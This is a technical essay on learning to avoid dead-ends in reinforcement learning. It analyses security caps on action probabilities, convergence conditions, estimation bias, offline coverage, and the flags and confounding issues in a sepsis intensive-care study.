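The 2019 theorem gives conditions under which the task values converge to the optimal ones:

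- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The exploration policy satisfies the security condition and visits every state that is not a dead-end infinitely often.
- The task values start at 0, and the step sizes satisfy the standard conditions for Q-learning.

The standard convergence conditions require the step sizes for each action to add up to infinity and their squares to have a finite sum. The first condition lets an estimate recover from any starting error, and the second makes random fluctuations die out. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th try satisfies both. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates keep fluctuating.

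Ordinary Q-learning must keep visiting dead-ends, as well as other states, to converge. The theorem does not require visits to dead-ends because the 2019 definition allows no positive reward in them. If the task has no penalty for failure, a dead-end's true task value is 0, which is also its initial value in the table.

This reasoning fails if the task penalises failure, as the 2019 definitions allow. Suppose reaching the platform gives a reward of 1 and reaching the ground gives −1, without discounting. From the first position of the ten-position ledge, always walking has a value of about −0.30. Stepping sideways has a true value of −1, but the agent's estimate stays at its initial 0 if it never learns about the slope. The greedy policy would then step off the ledge. With such a penalty, the agent must visit dead-ends often enough to learn their task values as well.

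The theorem alone cannot guarantee that the failure values converge, although Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri also cite it for this. A dead-end's failure value starts at 0 and has to fall to −1, so the agent must visit the dead-end to learn that value.

### Can a zero cap prevent the necessary visits?

The theorem requires the agent to visit every state outside the dead-ends infinitely often, while the caps make some actions increasingly rare. The two do not conflict when the values are exact, because a cap is then zero only if the action is certain to lead to a dead-end or to immediate failure. Dropping such an action never removes a route to a state that the agent needs to visit.

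During training, the caps are computed from estimated failure values, so a cap could wrongly reach zero. This cannot happen in a table if the failure values start at 0 and every step size is below 1. Each update moves an estimate only part of the way towards a target that is never below −1, so the estimate can approach −1 but never reach it. The cap also changes only when the agent tries the action, so between tries the chance of choosing it on each visit is at least its cap divided by the number of actions. An agent that keeps returning to the state will therefore eventually choose the action again. If every episode ends and a new one begins, the same argument extends from the starting state to every state the agent can reach, including the dead-ends.

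A step size of $1/n$ does not meet this requirement because the first step size is 1. If the robot's first run from L takes it straight to the ground, the value of running becomes −1 and its cap becomes 0. The robot will then not run from L again while another action there has a positive cap. This does little harm at L, where walking is better anyway, but on another ledge the same accident could rule out the only way across. Using $1/(n+1)$ avoids the problem and still satisfies the theorem's conditions.

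The choice of step size also affects how often the agent fails. Suppose a state has one perfectly safe action and one that always fails immediately. After $n$ failures, the cap on the fatal action is $0.9^n$ with a constant step size of 0.1, and $1/(n+1)$ with the decreasing one. The secure random walk would take the fatal action about this many times:

| Visits to the state | Failures, constant step size 0.1 | Failures, step size $1/(n+1)$ |
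|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 | 43 |
| 1,000,000 | 110 | 1,400 |

The decreasing step size has the better convergence guarantee, but over a million visits it leads to nearly thirteen times as many failures. Neither choice ever stops the failures completely.

A threshold that removes actions outright can break the visiting condition even when the values are stored in a table. Suppose the robot already knows the value of the slope, the constant step size is 0.1, and the program removes every action with an estimate below −0.2. The true value of walking from L is −0.1, but two slips in a row take the estimate from −0.1 to about −0.27. With a 10% chance of slipping, this happens about once in every hundred walks. The program then removes walking, and the removal is permanent because the robot can no longer collect the successes that would raise the estimate.

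Even without a threshold, the agent rarely tries actions that look dangerous, so an estimate that is too low lasts longer than one that is too high. The poster for *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* describes a similar problem, in which the bias of estimates based on the task policy "cannot be corrected without violating safety".

The argument for tables does not apply to neural networks, because an update after one action can change a network's estimates for many others. A cap may therefore fall to zero for an action the agent has never tried. The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum for every cap, but the agent will then sometimes take actions it has learned are fatal. On a bridge of 25 positions with one safe and two fatal actions at each, a minimum of 0.01 would make about 39% of crossings fail even after perfect learning.

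### Learning by failing

The caps give no protection at the start of training. Every cap is 1, so the robot at L is as likely to jump as to walk. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri argue that the security cap already applies before the failure values converge, but they assume that dead-ends have a value of −1 from the outset. In their own algorithm, dead-end values start at 0, and the agent can lower them only by failing.

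The delay before failure makes this worse. Suppose the slope is instead a chute that takes exactly ten steps to fall through, and jumping from L puts the robot at the top. Suppose also, for now, that the robot has only one action at each position in the chute.

The first fall changes only the estimate for the last position, because every earlier update used a next value of 0. The second fall changes the estimate for the position above it, and so on. The signal reaches the top of the chute on the tenth fall and the jump on the eleventh. Until then, nothing in the robot's table indicates that jumping is dangerous.

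With a step size of 1, each update moves the estimate all the way to its target, and the value of jumping drops to −1 on the eleventh fall. With a step size of 0.1, the eleventh fall lowers the value by only one hundred-billionth. After $n$ falls, the magnitude of the value equals the probability of at least 11 successes in $n$ independent trials, each with a 0.1 chance of success. The cap on the probability of jumping therefore takes about 107 falls to reach 0.5 and 152 to drop below 0.1.

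| How the program updates the estimates | First fall that changes the value of jumping | Falls until the cap on jumping is at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| During the fall, step size 1 | 11th | 11 |
| During the fall, step size 0.1 | 11th | 107 |
| Afterwards, from last step to first, step size 0.1 | 1st | 97 |
| Towards the final outcome of the episode, step size 0.1 | 1st | 7 |

Reversing the order of the updates changes the jump's estimate on the first fall, but reduces the total number of falls by only ten, because each of the eleven estimates still moves only a tenth of the way to its target on each update. Using the final outcome as the target is much faster, since the estimate for every action in a failed episode moves directly towards −1. But this also lowers the estimate for a safe walk along the ledge if the agent jumps later, so the program learns policy-based values, which have stricter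 caps.

The gravel slope is easier to learn about than the chute because it is a single state. The robot updates that state about ten times in each slide, and the signal does not have to pass through a chain of positions.

The robot needs more falls to learn about the chute when each position has more actions. The update uses the highest value at the next position, and an untried action still has the value 0. If each position has three actions, the robot must try all three before the highest value there drops below 0. Moving the signal up one position therefore takes at least three falls, and the robot has to fall at least 31 times before the value of jumping changes.

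Many deep-learning programs store past steps and reuse them in later updates. The robot in the chute could try each of the three actions at every position in just three falls, and the program could then repeat the updates on the stored steps until jumping had a value close to −1. This works well because the chute involves no chance. In a random environment, repeating the same few records gives no new information about how likely each result is, so the agent needs more experience.

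A designer can also get the failures from another source, such as a simulator or an existing dataset, but a real or simulated robot still has to produce them.

### The bridge game

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested the method on their bridge game, where every step off the bridge starts a fall of random length. They compared the secure random walk with Q-learning under three common ways of exploring:

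- Epsilon-greedy exploration took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise the one with the highest task value.
- Boltzmann exploration makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its task value.
- Count-based exploration favours what the agent has seldom tried or visited.

The inventors ran these three methods on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15, and the secure random walk on lengths 11, 15, 20 and 25. The conventional methods could need millions of episodes to reach a reasonable policy. The secure random walk converged much faster at length 15, and even at length 25 it took fewer than 3,000 episodes. The inventors mention tens of millions of episodes for conventional Q-learning. They also write that all three conventional methods converged more slowly at length 13 than at 15, which is probably a slip, since a longer bridge should be harder.

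The conventional methods do badly because they get little guidance before the agent first crosses the bridge. Boltzmann exploration chooses actions uniformly at random while all task values are equal. A count-based method favors rarely visited states, which can lead the agent into dead-ends. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* lists $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$ as typical bonuses for a state that the agent has visited $n$ times. In the bridge game, every square off the bridge is a dead-end, and an unvisited dead-end earns the same bonus as an unvisited square on the bridge.

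A rough calculation shows why the advantage grows with length. An agent with an even chance of moving forward at each step needs about 34 million attempts on average to take 25 steps forward in a row. The secure random walk can learn about each position separately. If each position has one safe action and two that fail immediately, and the step size is 0.1, the agent gets across about half the time after 41 failures with each fatal action at each position, or 2,050 in total. Doubling the length of the bridge slightly more than doubles the number of failures needed, while it squares the number of attempts for the random agent.

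The inventors also varied how much the agent exploited its task values on the bridge of length 11, setting $\epsilon$ to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent learned fastest at 1, where it never acted greedily. This makes sense before the first crossing, when all the task values are still zero. Suppose a bridge has ten positions with one safe and two fatal actions at each, and the secure random walk has already learned to avoid the fatal ones. If the program breaks ties at random, the agent crosses every time with $\epsilon = 1$, about 24% of the time with $\epsilon = 0.8$, and about once in 2,000 attempts with $\epsilon = 0.2$. A sensible schedule would therefore keep $\epsilon$ at 1 until the agent first reaches the goal.

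These results are good evidence that the method overcomes the bridge effect in a small tabular problem, but weaker evidence about other environments, because the designers built the game to have the bridge effect and little else.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In 2019 Fatemi and colleagues extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and compared the secure random walk with standard benchmarks on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of dangerous rooms. They also published their code.

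The game is a hard test because its rewards are very sparse. The original deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, never scored above zero on it during training (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023). *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method that had achieved the best results at the time. That method gave a deep Q-network an exploration bonus based on estimated visit counts and used a mixed Monte Carlo update, which combines the usual one-step target with the actual return from the rest of the episode.

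Avoiding death is not enough in such a game, because the secure random walk still chooses at random among safe moves. An agent that starts against a wall at one end of a safe corridor, and steps forward or back with equal probability, takes 10,000 steps on average to advance 100 places. The failure values cannot shorten this search, because they are the same all along the corridor.

A count-based bonus could encourage the agent to keep exploring, while the caps limit its visits to new dead-ends. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri suggest such combinations because the security condition restricts a policy without specifying how it should explore. On the bridge, the bonus would at first still lead the agent over the edge, and the caps would begin to prevent this only after the agent had fallen often enough to lower the failure values.

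## How estimation error weakens the guarantee

The cap theorem applies to the exact $Q_D^*$, but an agent in training has only an estimate. Suppose the robot's estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the robot has tried running from L about six times. On average, its estimate for running is then −0.3 instead of −0.64. With that estimate, the cap on the probability of running is 0.7, but the security condition allows only 0.4. A robot that runs 70% of the time and otherwise walks fails about 63% of the time, compared with 36% if it runs 40% of the time.

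An error in the other direction does not weaken the guarantee, because it only makes the cap stricter. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the estimates are above or below the true values.

### What an inexact estimate must satisfy

In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Fatemi and colleagues prove that the cap $\pi(s,a) \leq 1 + Q_D(s,a)$ still enforces the security condition if the estimate $Q_D$ meets three requirements (their Proposition 1):

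- Every action in a dead-end has a value of exactly −1.
- In all other states, no value is higher than its own Bellman update, so $Q_D(s,a) \leq \mathcal{T}Q_D(s,a)$.
- No value is positive.

The proof starts from the Bellman inequality and sorts the possible next states. Dead-ends contribute $-P_D$ to the update because their values are −1, and failures contribute $-F_D$ through the reward. The remaining states contribute some total $-\beta$, which cannot be positive because no value is. Therefore

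$$Q_D(s,a) \;\leq\; -P_D(s,a) - F_D(s,a) - \beta(s,a) \;\leq\; -P_D(s,a) - F_D(s,a),$$

and $1 + Q_D$ is at most $1 - P_D - F_D$, the limit in the security condition. Here $\beta$ replaces $M_D$, the later risk. It may be badly wrong, as long as it is not negative.

The ledge example shows why the proof needs all three requirements. If the slope had a value of −0.9, jumping could also have a value of −0.9, and so a cap of 0.1, even though it is always fatal. If a network gave L the impossible value of +0.5, the update for running would be $-0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.4$, and the cap would rise to 0.6. The estimate of −0.3 for running breaks the Bellman inequality because the update gives −0.64.

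Together, the requirements imply that $Q_D \leq Q_D^*$ everywhere. The Bellman update preserves order, so applying it repeatedly gives $Q_D \leq \mathcal{T}Q_D \leq \mathcal{T}^2Q_D \leq \dots$. Because $Q_D$ is never positive, none of these tables can exceed the one obtained by applying the same number of updates to a table of zeros. The tables that start from zero converge to $Q_D^*$, so $Q_D$ cannot exceed $Q_D^*$. The proposition therefore covers only estimates that never make an action look safer than it is, and the exact theorem is already enough for those.

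Security has a weaker requirement: a cap is valid whenever $Q_D \leq -P_D - F_D$, so an estimate may exceed the true value by as much as $M_D$. This margin is 0.55 for walking from the first position of the ten-position ledge, 0.04 for running from L, and zero for jumping.

Fatemi and colleagues point out that the true values of any fixed policy satisfy the Bellman inequality. They also expect the inequality to hold for many state-action pairs once training has converged, but warn that it may fail with neural networks. The warning deserves more weight than the expectation, because a converged estimate is only close to its own update and can still be slightly above or below it.

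### Why errors tend to make actions look safe

The target in Q-learning contains the highest estimate at the next state. If several actions there have the same true value and the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate usually has a positive error, even when the errors average zero. For $m$ equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between $-u$ and $u$, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

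$$u\,\frac{m-1}{m+1},$$

as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. This is half of $u$ for three actions and 92% of $u$ for the 25 treatments in the sepsis study. They also prove a minimum that does not depend on the source of the errors. If the errors at such a state sum to zero and their mean square is $C$, the highest estimate is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$ too high.

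These results hold when all actions have the same true value, as they do in a dead-end. At L, however, errors of up to 0.1 cause no bias, because walking still has the highest estimate. The bias is therefore largest in the states where the guarantee requires an exact value.

The bias also accumulates, because the failure function has no discount to weaken it. Suppose the highest estimate on the slope is always too high by an average of $b$. The state's value then satisfies

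$$V = -0.1 + 0.9V + b, \qquad V = -1 + 10b.$$

A bias of 0.01 per step raises the value of the slope to −0.9. If the slide lasted a hundred steps on average instead of ten, the same bias would raise it to 0, and the slope would look perfectly safe. Decreasing the learning rate eventually removes the random errors in a table, but a neural network may keep some of them indefinitely.

Van Hasselt's group tested for overestimation in practice by training deep Q-networks on Atari games and comparing the networks' value estimates with the returns the trained agents earned. In the six games they plotted, the estimates consistently ended up above the returns. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores dropped when the overestimation began. The games were deterministic, so chance events in the environment could not explain the errors.

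Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate its value. Fatemi and colleagues trained their medical networks this way. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum over several estimates of each action's value, and points out that averaging them would never remove the bias completely. For a failure function, taking the minimum helps by erring towards caution, but it may also block some safe actions.

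None of these techniques corrects values that are still falling from 0. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) cites a proof that double Q-learning slightly underestimates values under suitable assumptions. But if two half-trained tables both estimate a dead-end's value as −0.5, choosing an action with one table and evaluating it with the other still gives −0.5.

As a further precaution, Fatemi and colleagues flag dangerous states using the median of the action values instead of the maximum. In a dead-end, both should be −1, and the median is less sensitive to a few overestimates. Outside dead-ends, the median can be misleading. At L, for example, it is −0.64, although a robot that walks succeeds nine times in ten.

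### Starting at 0 or at −1

A table of zeros violates the Bellman inequality wherever an action can lead straight to failure. On the slope, for instance, each value is 0 but its update is −0.1. Jumping from L satisfies the inequality at first, because its value and update are both 0, but its cap is still 1 because the slope's value has not yet reached −1. If a table starts at 0, repeated full updates, which average over all possible next states, can only lower its values. Until the table converges, its estimates are never below their updates, which is the reverse of what the proposition requires.

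If the table starts at −1, full updates can only raise the values, so the table approaches its limit from below. Training can then stop at any point and the caps will be valid. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) uses the same principle to bound the value of a policy. If the starting bound is suitable, each update tightens it and keeps it valid.

Q-learning, however, updates from single outcomes. In a dead-end this makes no difference, because every outcome gives a target of −1 and the estimates stay correct. Elsewhere, a lucky outcome can push an estimate too high. Suppose running from L has its correct value of −0.64 and the step size is 0.1. If the next run leaves the robot at L, which happens 40% of the time, the estimate rises to −0.586 and the cap to 0.414, just over the limit. If the step size stays at 0.1, the estimate will be above −0.6 about a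 third of the time, however long training lasts.

Fatemi and colleagues list starting the estimates at −1 as a case that formally satisfies the inequality. This is correct for full updates, but for Q-learning in a random environment the inequality holds only on average. Each target is −1 if the action led to a dead-end or to failure, and at most 0 otherwise. After any given number of tries, the average estimate is therefore no higher than $-P_D - F_D$, although an individual estimate may be higher.

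Starting the values at −1 can make an exploring agent keep repeating the first action that works, because every untried action looks fatal. All caps are 0 at first, so the secure random walk chooses uniformly. The first successful walk from L raises the value of walking to −0.9 and its cap to 0.1, while the caps on the other actions remain at 0. From then on, the robot always walks from L, which is a good choice there. On another ledge, however, it could always take a poor route that happened to work once. Starting at −1 is better suited to data that someone else has already collected.

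Proposition 1 is stated more carefully than Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's claim that the cap applies before the values converge. It includes the dead-end values as an explicit assumption and requires only an inequality, whereas their argument sets every estimate equal to its own Bellman update.

### When dead-end values fall short of −1

Fatemi and colleagues also consider dead-end values that have reached only $-(1-\varepsilon)$. If the other two requirements still hold, dead-ends contribute $-(1-\varepsilon)P_D$ to the update, and

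$$Q_D \leq -(1-\varepsilon)P_D - F_D \leq -(1-\varepsilon)(P_D + F_D).$$

If the danger $P_D + F_D$ is at least $\lambda$, the cap therefore guarantees only

$$\pi(s,a) \leq 1 - (1-\varepsilon)\lambda$$

instead of $1-\lambda$. The table applies this to two levels of danger. To show how much experience each shortfall represents, it assumes that the robot has only one action on the slope and that the step size is 0.1. Each fall then reduces $\varepsilon$ by a tenth.

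| Shortfall $\varepsilon$ | Falls needed to reach it from 0 | Limit when $\lambda = 1$ (exact limit 0) | Limit when $\lambda = 0.6$ (exact limit 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 0.01 | 0.406 |

Estimation error weakens the guarantee most for the most dangerous actions. On a bridge of 25 positions, even a shortfall of 0.05 could let a policy choose a fatal action 5% of the time at each position, and that policy would fail on 72% of crossings.

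For actions with some later risk, $M_D$ can offset part of the error. When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, running from L has a value of $-0.45 - 0.1 - 0.04 = -0.59$ and a cap of 0.41, while the general formula would allow 0.46.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest more conservative thresholds to compensate. A designer who knows an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ can also correct the caps. The inequality above gives $P_D + F_D \leq -Q_D/(1-\varepsilon)$, so a policy is secure if it caps each action's probability at $1 + Q_D/(1-\varepsilon)$, or at 0 if this number is negative. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the corrected caps are 0 for jumping and about 0.34 for running.

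### Is it exponentially easier to learn what to avoid?

Dead-ends lead only to other dead-ends or to failure, so their values do not depend on the rest of the environment. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that learning which treatments to avoid is "an exponentially smaller problem" than learning the best ones, at least for value tables initialized to −1. They reason that the program need not learn the values of the exponentially growing number of sequences that might follow the other treatments. When discussing limitations, they repeat the claim without restricting it to tables and extend it to the success function $Q_R$.

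Dead-end values are independent, but the word "exponentially" is hard to justify. Q-learning stores one value for each state and action, whatever the reward, so it doesn't enumerate the roughly $10^{25}$ possible sequences of 25 treatments over 18 steps. Ignoring states outside the dead-ends saves only the entries for those states, and in the bridge game most states are dead-ends.

The restriction to tables started at −1 weakens the claim further. If we add 1 to every entry and target, the table starts at 0, a failure has a target of 0 and the good ending has a target of 1. Learning $Q_R$ uses the same starting values and targets, so the two programs make the same updates at every step, and the failure function needs exactly as much experience as the success function. On the ten-position ledge, no value changes until the robot first reaches the platform, so the bridge effect returns, although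 the failure function was supposed to overcome it.

A table of −1s gives valid caps without any learning, but the caps are all 0, so no policy can obey them. The claim leaves out that the agent still has to learn which actions are acceptable. A more modest claim is reasonable. Inaccurate values outside dead-ends do not endanger security as long as they are too low, so a program can identify a dangerous action without knowing the best one.

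### Life-Gate, a test with a known answer

In a small grid, the true dead-ends are known in advance, so we can see where a half-trained function is wrong. In Life-Gate, the agent observes only its coordinates, so its observations don't show when it has moved from an ordinary square to a dead-end square. The drift to the right is 40% in ordinary squares and 70% in dead-end squares, where the agent's choices have no effect.

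Fatemi and colleagues started both tables at 0 and stopped training early. A square looked like a dead-end if its $V_D$ was below −0.7 and its $V_R$ was below 0.7. Most squares were on the correct side of these thresholds, but there were two kinds of error.

Some dead-ends in the top row of the dead-end area failed the test. Their success values were correctly 0, so the error was in $V_D$, which had not yet fallen to −0.7. Few episodes may have entered the top row, and because an agent in the dead-end area can only move right or stay put, the values in each row are updated only during episodes that enter it. A value above −0.7 means a shortfall $\varepsilon$ of more than 0.3, so the cap could let the policy choose an action that leads directly to such a square more than 30% of the time.

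The other error was the false alarm from $V_R$, which made a harmless corner look like a dead-end. (The paper places this corner at the upper left in one passage and at the top right in another.) Learning $Q_R$ from 0 is equivalent to learning $Q_D$ from −1, so the experiment in effect compares two starting values for $Q_D$. The start at 0 missed real dead-ends, and the start equivalent to −1 produced the false alarm.

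The walls also had a value of 0, because the table started at 0 and the agent never entered them. Any other square the agent had never visited would look just as safe on a map of $V_D$.

Life-Gate supports the theory, but it is an easy test. Fatemi and colleagues knew the true dead-ends when they judged the thresholds. They also stored the values in a table, so an error in one square's value could not spread through a neural network to unrelated squares.

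### Checks before relying on the caps

Clipping the estimates to the range from −1 to 0 keeps them from being positive, but it biases them slightly upward at dead-ends, where the true value is −1. If the errors there are evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1, clipping sets the negative ones to zero and leaves an average error of +0.025. The designer should also record how often the network's raw values fall outside the range, because frequent clipping is a sign that training has gone wrong.

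The Bellman residual is the difference $Q_D(s,a) - \mathcal{T}Q_D(s,a)$, and a positive residual breaks the Bellman inequality. The estimate of −0.3 has a residual of +0.34. When the robot runs from L, each single target is either −1 or −0.1, so even the exact value never matches one of them. The designer therefore has to average the targets over many similar records before comparing them with the estimate.

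Values can be inaccurate even when their residuals are small. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that one value function can have a lower absolute Bellman error than another for every state and action without being closer to the true value for any of them. For example, if a table of zeros estimates the failure function in a ten-step chute, nine of the ten positions have a residual of 0, although all ten values are wrong by 1. If the slope has a value of −0.5, the residual there is only 0.05.

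The size of the residuals and the length of the episodes together limit how much the estimates can be too high. Suppose no residual is greater than $\rho$, and the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate ends its episodes after at most $N$ further steps on average. Each step can add at most $\rho$ to the error, so no estimate is more than $\rho N$ too high. On the slope, this bound is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, which equals the actual error. To keep errors below 0.1 in episodes of 18 steps, residuals would have to stay below about 0.006.

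Training can also enforce the inequality. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) makes it a constraint when estimating a policy's values, so that the estimates stay below the true values even with function approximation. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) turns the constraint into a penalty that can replace the usual loss in a deep Q-network, with a fixed lower bound that would be −1 for a failure function. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. The estimates are also meant to stay below the discounted returns, which are higher than the undiscounted ones for a failure function, so a designer would still have to correct for the discount.

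The designer can check calibration by grouping recorded actions by their estimated values and counting how many of the episodes ended in failure. Because $-Q_D^*$ is the minimum risk of failure, this check detects only estimates that are too low. If actions with an estimated value of −0.64 are followed by failure only 40% of the time, the estimate is too pessimistic. But if the robot behaves randomly after running from L, it fails 86% of the time, which is consistent with both the correct minimum of 64% and a mistaken estimate of 30%.

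To catch the more dangerous error, the designer can make the robot run once from L, preferably in a simulator, and then always take the action with the highest estimate. Given an estimate of −0.3, the designer would expect 6 failures in 20 trials, but given the true value, about 13. If the robot fails more often than the estimate implies, the estimate is too high for the policy the robot would follow, even if some better policy could match it.

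Dead-ends are easier to check because later behaviour does not matter. A single successful episode that passes through a supposed dead-end shows that the state is not one. If 300 independent restarts from a state all fail under a mixture of policies, the chance of survival under that mixture is below 1%, with 95% confidence. A $V_D$ of −0.7 in such a state is probably about 0.3 too high, which gives the designer an estimate of $\varepsilon$ for correcting the caps.

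When only old records are available, the designer can use the same program to train $Q_D^\pi$ for the policy that produced them. The learned values should match the failure rates observed in episodes left out of training. If they don't, the $Q_D$ trained on the same data is probably unreliable too.

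## Training from fixed records: coverage, the sepsis study and risk-averse estimates

A program trained on fixed records cannot reduce its estimation errors by collecting more experience, as an exploring agent can. Its learning therefore depends on coverage, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions whose values the designer wants to estimate.

### Actions that nobody tried

Suppose the records come from a robot that always walked, both at L and on the slope, and the table of failure values starts at 0. Running and jumping never get an update, so they keep the value 0 in both places. This does the most damage on the slope. The update for walking there uses the highest value at the next state, which is the 0 of an untried action, so the estimate for walking settles at

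$$0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 0 = -0.1.$$

The slope's value is the highest of its action values, so it stays at 0. Walking from L also has value 0, because the slope looks as safe as the platform. Every cap at L is 1, even if the records contain thousands of slides to the ground.

If the table starts at −1 instead, the slope keeps its correct value and walking from L gets −0.1. Running and jumping from L stay at −1, so both look certain to be fatal, although running is not. A neural network estimates the value of an untried action from similar recorded cases, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

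The security guarantee does not cover these values. Proposition 1 requires every action in a dead-end to have the value −1, and the records provide no way to confirm this for actions they don't contain.

One remedy is to change the update so that it uses the highest value among the recorded actions only:

$$V_D(s') = \max_{a' \text{ recorded in } s'} Q_D(s',a').$$

This gives the slope a value of −1 and walking from L a value of −0.1. The exact solution is the negative of the smallest chance of failure for an agent that takes only recorded actions after its next step. Such an agent cannot do better than one that can choose any action, so the values are never above $Q_D^*$, and the caps on recorded actions are valid. The designer has to set the cap on every unrecorded action to 0. At L, this leaves a cap of 0.9 on walking and 0 on everything else, which no policy can satisfy.

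Coverage is also a matter of degree. If ten patients in the same state received a treatment and all survived, a true death rate of 26% would still be consistent with the data at 95% confidence. In practice no two patients have the same measurements, so the program has to pool patients who look similar, and the effective number of cases depends on how it pools them.

### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who were in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Of these, 17,730 survived and 1,881 (9.6%) died, counting deaths within 48 hours of the last observation. The data contain 44 variables and the treatment for every four hours of a stay. Each treatment is one of 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

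The program has three neural networks. Because one set of measurements does not fully describe a patient's condition, the state-construction network compresses the history of measurements and treatments into 64 numbers. It learns by predicting the next measurements. The D-network and the R-network take these numbers as the state and estimate $Q_D$ and the success values $Q_R$, respectively, for all 25 treatments. Both learn by double Q-learning without a discount.

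The researchers trained the networks on 75% of the patients, used 5% for validation and tested on the remaining 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Deaths are rare among the recorded steps, so each training batch of 64 steps contained 62 drawn at random from all the data and 2 from the final steps of patients who died.

A treatment gets a red flag if its $Q_D$ is below −0.25 and its $Q_R$ is below 0.75. The yellow thresholds are −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a patient's state, the program applies the same thresholds to the median value over the 25 treatments. The table gives the share of test patients with a red flag at different times before the end of their record.

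| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Among patients who died, yellow flags marked the states of another 9.7% at 48 hours before death and 13.4% at 24 hours, compared with about 1.5% of survivors at both times. The yellow rates apparently exclude patients with a red flag, since some are lower than the red rates. Most patients who died therefore had no flag a day before death. The 2.7% at 48 hours represents at most eight people.

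The false-positive rates are low, but survivors outnumber the patients who died by about nine to one. If that ratio also held at 24 hours, about three in ten of the red-flagged treatments went to patients who survived.

Long-lasting flags were more strongly associated with death. Among the patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours at some point, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Most patients in both groups began their stay without a flag, and 89.3% of those who died had none in their first eight hours. Fatemi and colleagues take this as evidence that the patients who died did not arrive in a hopeless state.

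### How much do the flags establish?

The thresholds do not support Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that dead-ends exist in real clinical data, or their description of the 2.7% of patients flagged at 48 hours as already on unavoidable dead-end trajectories. A dead-end has a value of −1, while an exact value of −0.25 means that the best later treatment would still save up to three patients in four. If the value is a median over treatments, the best treatment may be safer still, and even L would get a red flag. In their discussion of ethics, the researchers also warn against reading red flags as exact mathematical dead-ends.

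They also chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' values, so the flag rates for those patients are probably somewhat better than they would be for new patients.

The extra deaths in each batch make the values harder to read as probabilities. Suppose a stay lasts 12 steps on average. A random draw of 62 steps then contains about half a death, so adding two makes deaths about five times as common in training as in the data. If a treatment leads to immediate death with probability $p$ and training gives deaths $w$ times their natural weight, the network learns

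$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

With $w = 5$, a true risk of 6.25% becomes 25%, which is the red threshold. The error carries back to earlier steps. If a patient faces a 1% risk of death at each of 12 steps, the true total is about 11%, but the network would estimate it at about 45%. The R-network learns from the same kind of batch, so it has the same bias and cannot correct the D-network.

This bias makes treatments look more dangerous, so it does not loosen the caps. It leaves values of exactly 0 and −1 unchanged. Overestimation pushes the values the other way, and nobody knows which error is larger. A designer can keep the additional deaths and remove the bias by weighting every death by $1/w$ in the training loss.

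Withdrawal of care is a harder problem because it affects what the recorded deaths mean. The researchers published extracts from the charts of three patients who died, and all three mention limits on treatment or a possible move to comfort care. One patient died shortly after the family asked for comfort care only. In another case, the last note records a plan to remove the breathing tube.

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Doctors withdraw care from 80, who all die, and continue treating 20, of whom 5 survive. The records show a death rate of 95%, but if the 80 would have done as well as the others, the rate under continued treatment would be 75%. Stopping care is not one of the 25 treatments, so the program cannot distinguish deaths after care was withdrawn from deaths despite treatment. If flags led doctors to withdraw care more often, later records would also appear to confirm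 the flags.

Unmeasured causes make it hard to tell whether a treatment caused a death. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill, with a 5% risk of death, and half are severely ill, with a 50% risk. The two groups look the same in the recorded variables, but doctors can tell them apart and give a high dose to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Even if the dose has no effect, 41% of the patients who get it die, compared with 14% of the others.

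This matters for the researchers' claim that better treatments were available. They studied 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, all with at least 24 hours of data before their first flag and 16 hours after it. The two groups had similar estimated values before the flag and diverged afterwards. The values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatments given also had lower estimated values than the fifth-best of the 25 treatment options.

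Doctors may have increased treatment because the patients were getting worse. The fall in values before the first flag is also partly due to selection, because the flag marks when they first cross the threshold. The comparison with the fifth-best treatment is weak too, because random errors would put the fifth-highest estimate above most of the others even if all 25 treatments worked equally well. Some of the highest estimates may also belong to treatments that patients in that state rarely received.

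Before the flag, survivors and the patients who died looked alike on average in the variables that Fatemi and colleagues compared. They argue that this rules out inherent differences between the two groups, but the groups could still have differed in other variables or in ways that averages don't show.

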